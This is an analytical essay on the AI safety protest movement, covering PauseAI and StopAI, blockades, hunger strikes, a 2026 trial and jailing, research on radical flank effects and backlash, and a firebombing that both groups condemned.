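Anton Leicht thinks that a mass movement for AI safety would drift from its purpose, partly because it would need allies like these. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that popular movements need fixed demands, while useful AI policy changes with the technology. A movement formed to stop AI development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now have an unworkable demand. Leaders who change a demand risk looking like traitors, and AI safety has no public measure of progress to justify the change. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, could move from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to the number of deaths.

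PauseAI has already survived one such change. In 2023 it wanted a halt to models more powerful than GPT-4, a level companies passed long ago, and its supporters have since marched in larger numbers for a halt to frontier research. A broad demand seems to last better than Leicht expects, at least in a small group of committed people. But he also points out that a vaguer demand makes it easier for legislators to satisfy the public with a law that does little for safety. The pauses on data-centre permits fit this worry, because they respond to public anger about AI without requiring any company to test a model.

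Leicht also expects more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment and hostility to technology companies, to take over the movement. There are signs of this in London. Only about half of the February marchers came with PauseAI, and Mills reported that the marchers on 5 December wanted a halt to data-centre expansion as well as urgent regulation. These causes have not taken over PauseAI itself, which still demanded a moratorium on advanced AI at its November rally. But the message tests suggest that it could grow faster by campaigning on other issues, so it will still be tempted to switch to them.

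Leicht also worries that organised protest will make genuine public support look manufactured. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. He credits that vote partly to grassroots opposition that legislators believed was real, and thinks they would have discounted the opposition if safety funders had visibly organised it. He argues that a legislator fears 5,000 activists because of the much wider public mood they seem to represent, not because of their own votes.

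This is plausible, but he offers no case of it happening to AI protesters. He says that Trump administration officials track the money behind AI safety groups and dismiss advice they can link to the groups' main funders, which is different from dismissing voters. PauseAI's small budget makes the charge harder to sustain, and a legislator who suspects a crowd is artificial can check it against Annenberg's polls. The danger would grow if a few rich donors began funding most of the movement.

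Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. He suggests similar groups for workers and artists. The message tests support him, because messages about children and jobs move people more than messages about extinction do. It is much less clear whether such groups would ever use their influence to try to prevent a catastrophe.

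### Experts or voters

Some skeptics think legislators need to hear from experts who agree with one another, and that public pressure could make things worse. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that politicians who merely respond to a worried public might restrict useful AI products and miss the dangerous research. The commenter's model was the treaty process on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, where governments acted on a scientific consensus. But campaigners had also mobilised the public against CFCs, and the commenter allowed that public mobilisation can help if it grows out of the experts' consensus and directs politicians to it.

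The campaign group ControlAI is good evidence for the value of quiet persuasion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that ControlAI, with three full-time staff, got more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, using the extinction argument that the public responds to so badly. However, politicians risk little by signing a statement, and no AI law had followed by October 2026, as PauseAI's leaders would have predicted.

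Millions of people have marched about climate change even though the science is technical, so the public may not need to follow the technical details of AI risk to protest about it. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in 2025, Social Change Lab argued that a movement needs a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a good story, resources and a political opening. It didn't list technical understanding. But the article also said that AI's risks often felt too abstract or distant for people to connect with, and that AI had not yet had its triggering event.

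The news of September 2026 came close to being one, but few of the people who then signed up with PauseAI UK went on to march. *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) had described civil society's response to AI as small and divided between people working on present harms and people working on extinction risk. It put funding for civic safety work at less than 0.1 per cent of global AI funding.

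### The precedent of genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified crops beat a rich industry without very large marches. Few Europeans knew about the technology in the 1980s, but between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Major supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products in 1998 and 1999, several governments imposed national bans, and the EU approved no new modified crops from 1999 to 2002.

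Small, theatrical protests drew a lot of press coverage. The campaigners were also lucky with their timing. The first genetically modified crops reached Europe in 1996, during the mad cow disease scare, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made news the following year. Neither the scare nor the cloning had much to do with the safety of modified food, but groups that had been organising since the 1980s were ready to use both. This supports PauseAI's view that an organisation has to exist before the crisis.

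This case also counts against the claim that legislators wait for experts to agree, since European governments acted without a scientific consensus that the crops were dangerous. But if protest can stop a technology whether or not experts think it is harmful, a successful protest movement does not guarantee good policy.

The campaigners had advantages that PauseAI lacks. Shoppers gained little from modified food and could easily refuse to buy it, so supermarkets had a commercial reason to give in. By contrast, 59 per cent of Americans in Annenberg's summer survey had used AI at least a few times in the past month. Investors will also fund AI companies through years of losses in the hope of much larger profits. Green parties that shared the campaigners' aims were in the French and German governments. A few European countries could also block approvals for the whole EU, whereas no small group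 of countries can stop American and Chinese companies from training more powerful models.

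## Blockades, hunger strikes and the risk of backlash

Some AI safety activists have gone beyond legal marches and tried blocking doors or going on hunger strike. These protests could attract reporters, but they could also change public support for moderate groups like PauseAI. Researchers call this change a radical flank effect, positive if support rises and negative if it falls.

### StopAI's blockade and the trial

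On 22 February 2025, StopAI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS* (2026). They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain. The blockade probably disrupted little work because it was a Saturday.

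Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses illegal conduct if it was meant to prevent a more serious harm, and subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evidence about the danger. The court quashed the subpoena in December 2025. About 20 StopAI members held a press conference on the day Kaufmyn was due in court. The only news outlet to answer their emailed invitation was Gazetteer SF, which published *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

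In June 2026 the jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The jurors did not accept that fear of AI justified breaking the law, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Kaufmyn, 69, went to jail on 14 August. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) and the Human Rights Research Center's *AI Safety Protester Jailed* report a 14-day sentence, but IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports seven days.

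She may have been the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting against AI. Several outlets described her as the first person jailed for it, but Fortune (2026) reported that Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of StopAI, had entered the county jail the previous December, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

Kaufmyn's jailing drew far more coverage than the trial had. According to thenote.app's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed*, reports appeared in several countries and supporters called her the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". Democracy Now!, an American news programme, broadcast her speaking from jail. She talked about surveillance, fascism, lost jobs and suicides as well as the risk to humanity, and said that technology executives expect to be uploaded and made immortal. That last claim might have led people hearing about AI risk for the first time to dismiss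 the rest.

The prosecution did not end the disruptive protests. Four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. Police arrested at least four people for blocking the doors, including Reichstadter (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). The crowd had thinned considerably by then, so the turnout is weak evidence of how many people support blockades.

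### The hunger strikes

Reichstadter had also begun a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 1 September 2025, taking vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. He was one of three men fasting that month, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to its development. He stopped after 30 days without a reply from Amodei, saying that his body was beginning to shut down.

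The other two, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, held shorter fasts outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter did. He wanted the company to say it would stop releasing more advanced models if its main competitors stopped too, but he ended his fast without getting that promise.

One critic in the effective altruism community thought Reichstadter's fast was closer to self-harm than to legitimate protest. The critic reasoned that a hunger strike can work by coercing its target or by attracting attention. The critic believed that Anthropic was not going to give in and that, because most people gave AI safety so little thought, the only people likely to notice already agreed with Reichstadter.

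The critic was right about coercion, since neither company made the concession the strikers wanted, but was too pessimistic about attention, since the fasts reached the general press. The fasts may also have helped the movement organise. Trazzi later helped organise the legal Stop the AI Race march in March 2026, and Reichstadter joined it. Futurism quoted Trazzi calling it "the biggest AI safety protest in US history", though at most a couple of hundred people came. Trazzi might have organised the march without fasting first.

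A new hunger strike began outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender, 22, was still fasting on 2 December and that several people had skipped Thanksgiving dinner in solidarity. Callender listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one was met (TechSpot, 2026, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*). Some would transform the company, such as ending all AI training or spending at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*). Another requires only a warning that AI might kill everyone.

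Callender's demand for a warning is easier for Anthropic to meet than Reichstadter's demands were. The company already warns about catastrophic risks, so it could end the strike without changing its position much. But a warning would not slow AI development, so Callender could win this demand without bringing a pause any closer.

### Disliking the protesters and disliking the cause

Disruptive tactics get attention, but people usually think less of activists who use them, and the movement tends to lose support. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff called this "the activist's dilemma" in 2020. They ran six experiments in which people read about milder or more extreme protests, for causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Extreme protests lowered support for the movement in all six and for its central cause in five.

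Later studies of climate protest agree that disruptive protests are unpopular, but differ on whether they change people's views of the cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, on 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, who read about either a peaceful rally or activists blockading and spray-painting a building. In both, people judged the disruptive activists more immoral and supported their group less. But in the British experiment, those who read about the disruptive protest became more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it than those who read about the rally. In Germany, Philippe Joly's survey experiment on obstructive protests found that people disliked the tactics but did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals.

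In the largest of these experiments, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who saw the extreme protests were less supportive of the activists and of climate policies, and less willing to join the climate movement. These effects were larger for more extreme protests.

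The French result deserves more weight than the British one because the sample was about 16 times larger and the researchers registered their plans in advance. The French study also measured support for policies, and people can become more worried about a problem without supporting any particular solution. But researchers showed a protest to every participant in these experiments. In real life, many people would never have heard of the issue without the disruption, and the experiments don't measure that benefit.

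It is unclear whether AI protesters should expect more or less backlash than climate protesters. Jarren Nylund, who worked on the Australian and British experiments, suggests that support for climate action survives disruptive protests because people already see the problem as urgent. Far fewer people see AI that way, so support for AI safety may be easier to lose. Blocking companies' doors rather than motorways, as StopAI does, may not reduce the backlash, since Nylund and his colleagues found that people judged protesters no less harshly for targeting a fossil fuel company's headquarters than for targeting a shopping centre.

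### Whether moderates gain from the contrast

A disruptive group can lose support for itself while increasing support for other groups. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). Participants read about an animal rights or climate group, whose tactics and demands the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same.

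In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. People who read about this rated their support for the moderate group at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 69 among those who read about peaceful marches. Their stated willingness to act for the moderates was also higher, at 53 compared with 49. The animal rights experiment gave a similar result. In both experiments, the moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and people then identified with them more. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

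Radical demands made little difference. This counts against the idea that campaigners can widen the Overton window, the range of policies people regard as politically acceptable, by asking for a lot. If the finding applies to AI, PauseAI's call for a pause will not by itself make a think tank's request for safety tests look modest, because PauseAI uses moderate tactics, though StopAI's blockades might have that effect.

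The main evidence from a real campaign concerns Just Stop Oil, a British climate group whose members climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed the same people through YouGov just before and just after the protests. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 answered the second. Support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent.

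Climate Emergency Fund cites that rise as evidence of a radical flank effect, but it could have come from news coverage of COP27, a United Nations climate summit held at the same time. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth, which is better evidence. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* argues that the summit can't easily explain this pattern. If it did, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with greater support for climate policies, but that association was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

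This argument is good but not conclusive. People who followed the news more closely that fortnight may have learned more about both groups, and the survey presented the two together, which could have made them seem more different. Even if the researchers are right, the radicals helped a moderate organisation without winning support for its policies. A StopAI blockade could likewise gain PauseAI sympathisers without changing support for a pause.

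In one of two experiments, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (*The Radical Flank*, 2024) found that people supported a peaceful protest group more when it appeared alongside a violent one. They gave 485 people in Britain a fictitious news article about students protesting over a university's catering, and 455 Americans one about a campaign against fracking. In the British study, support for a peaceful group averaged 4.1 on a seven-point scale when the other group was violent and 3.4 when it was peaceful. In the American study, the increase was small and not statistically significant overall, though it was significant among people who sympathised with the cause. The violent group did worse beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one.

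The French researchers also looked for a gain in support for a more moderate climate group and found none. Together, these studies give moderates some reason to hope for a small benefit, and none found that radicals reduced support for a separate moderate group. The better-supported danger is that disruption reduces support for the policy itself.

For AI protests, either effect on the general public is probably tiny so far. Before the M25 protests, 87 per cent of those surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. StopAI could barely attract a reporter to its press conference, and people who have never heard of StopAI cannot compare PauseAI with it.

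### The lockdown and the attack on Altman's home

Two other events, unlike the blockades and hunger strikes, involved violence or the fear of it. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over fears of an attack. Police had warned that Sam Kirchner, StopAI's other co-founder, might be a violent threat to the company, and he then disappeared. Gazetteer SF reported that Kaufmyn used the livestream of the press conference before her trial to ask him to get in touch.

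In April 2026 someone firebombed Altman's home. The accused man's known link to PauseAI was that he had been on its public Discord server. Both PauseAI and StopAI condemned the attack. Being on an open server isn't evidence that PauseAI directed or encouraged him, but a movement that recruits through such servers can't choose everyone who joins, so PauseAI could be linked to another attacker in the same way.

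Opponents used the attack to argue that warnings of extinction encourage violence. Condemning the attack does not fully answer them, because they object to what activists say rather than what their organisations do. At Kaufmyn's press conference, David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, urged people to take nonviolent action but also said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes a statement in which StopAI members defend their blockades as a way to protect their own lives from an imminent threat. Someone who takes that language literally might ask why the response should stay nonviolent.

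Attacking one executive would not stop his company, let alone its competitors, and Wasow's work on the 1960s suggests that violence can lose a cause votes. A warning does not become false because a violent person believes it, but activists who describe AI as an immediate threat to everyone's life have a particular reason to explain why violence would be wrong and would fail.

No published poll isolates the effect of the firebombing, the blockades or the hunger strikes on public opinion. Annenberg happened to run one survey before the firebombing and one after, and support for more AI regulation did not drop between them. That is some evidence against a large and lasting backlash, but the surveys were months apart and measured views on regulation rather than on activists.

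### Can people tell the groups apart?

Anton Leicht argues that radicals help moderates only when the two are clearly distinct, and doubts that they are in AI safety. Simpson and colleagues similarly think the benefit could shrink, or even turn into harm, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one. Social Change Lab suggests that radicals may help most in large movements, where the differences between the groups are easier to see.

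The experiments by Dasch and colleagues weakly support Leicht's claim. In the American study, where the moderates gained little, the two groups had once been one and had split over tactics, according to the article. The British article didn't mention a shared past. But the studies also differed in country, issue and the kind of violence, so the split may not explain why the American moderates gained little. To test Leicht's claim properly, researchers would have to vary only how closely the groups seemed to be connected.

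PauseAI and StopAI have this kind of shared past. Holly Elmore told Fortune that she had kicked StopAI's founders out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. Expelling them and banning illegal protest are what a moderate group should do if it wants to look distinct. Even so, Fortune discussed the two together as groups facing questions after the attack on Altman. Other connections also make the groups harder to tell apart. Reichstadter has joined legal marches as well as blockades, and StopAI's press coordinator described Krueger's nonprofit as loosely affiliated with StopAI.

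In 2022 Reichstadter also fasted for two weeks over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, according to UnHerd (2026). This record makes it easier for conservatives to treat AI safety as another left-wing cause, although the experiments by Simpson and colleagues give no sign that Republicans punish moderates more for having a radical flank.

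Some writers on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, want the field to avoid activism altogether. They worry that people will take technical warnings less seriously if the warnings are associated with a political campaign. Others reply that researchers can keep their standards while campaigners make the public case, and that without activism, politicians may hear little from voters about AI safety.

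In September 2026, British politicians still gave a serious hearing to an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction, five months after the firebombing and weeks after Kaufmyn went to jail. This counts against the strongest version of the worry about backlash. But officials and their advisers could react differently from the public, because they may know which researchers appear beside which activists. The surveys and experiments on radical flanks sampled ordinary citizens, so they can't show whether a researcher who speaks at a StopAI event loses influence with the people who write AI policy.
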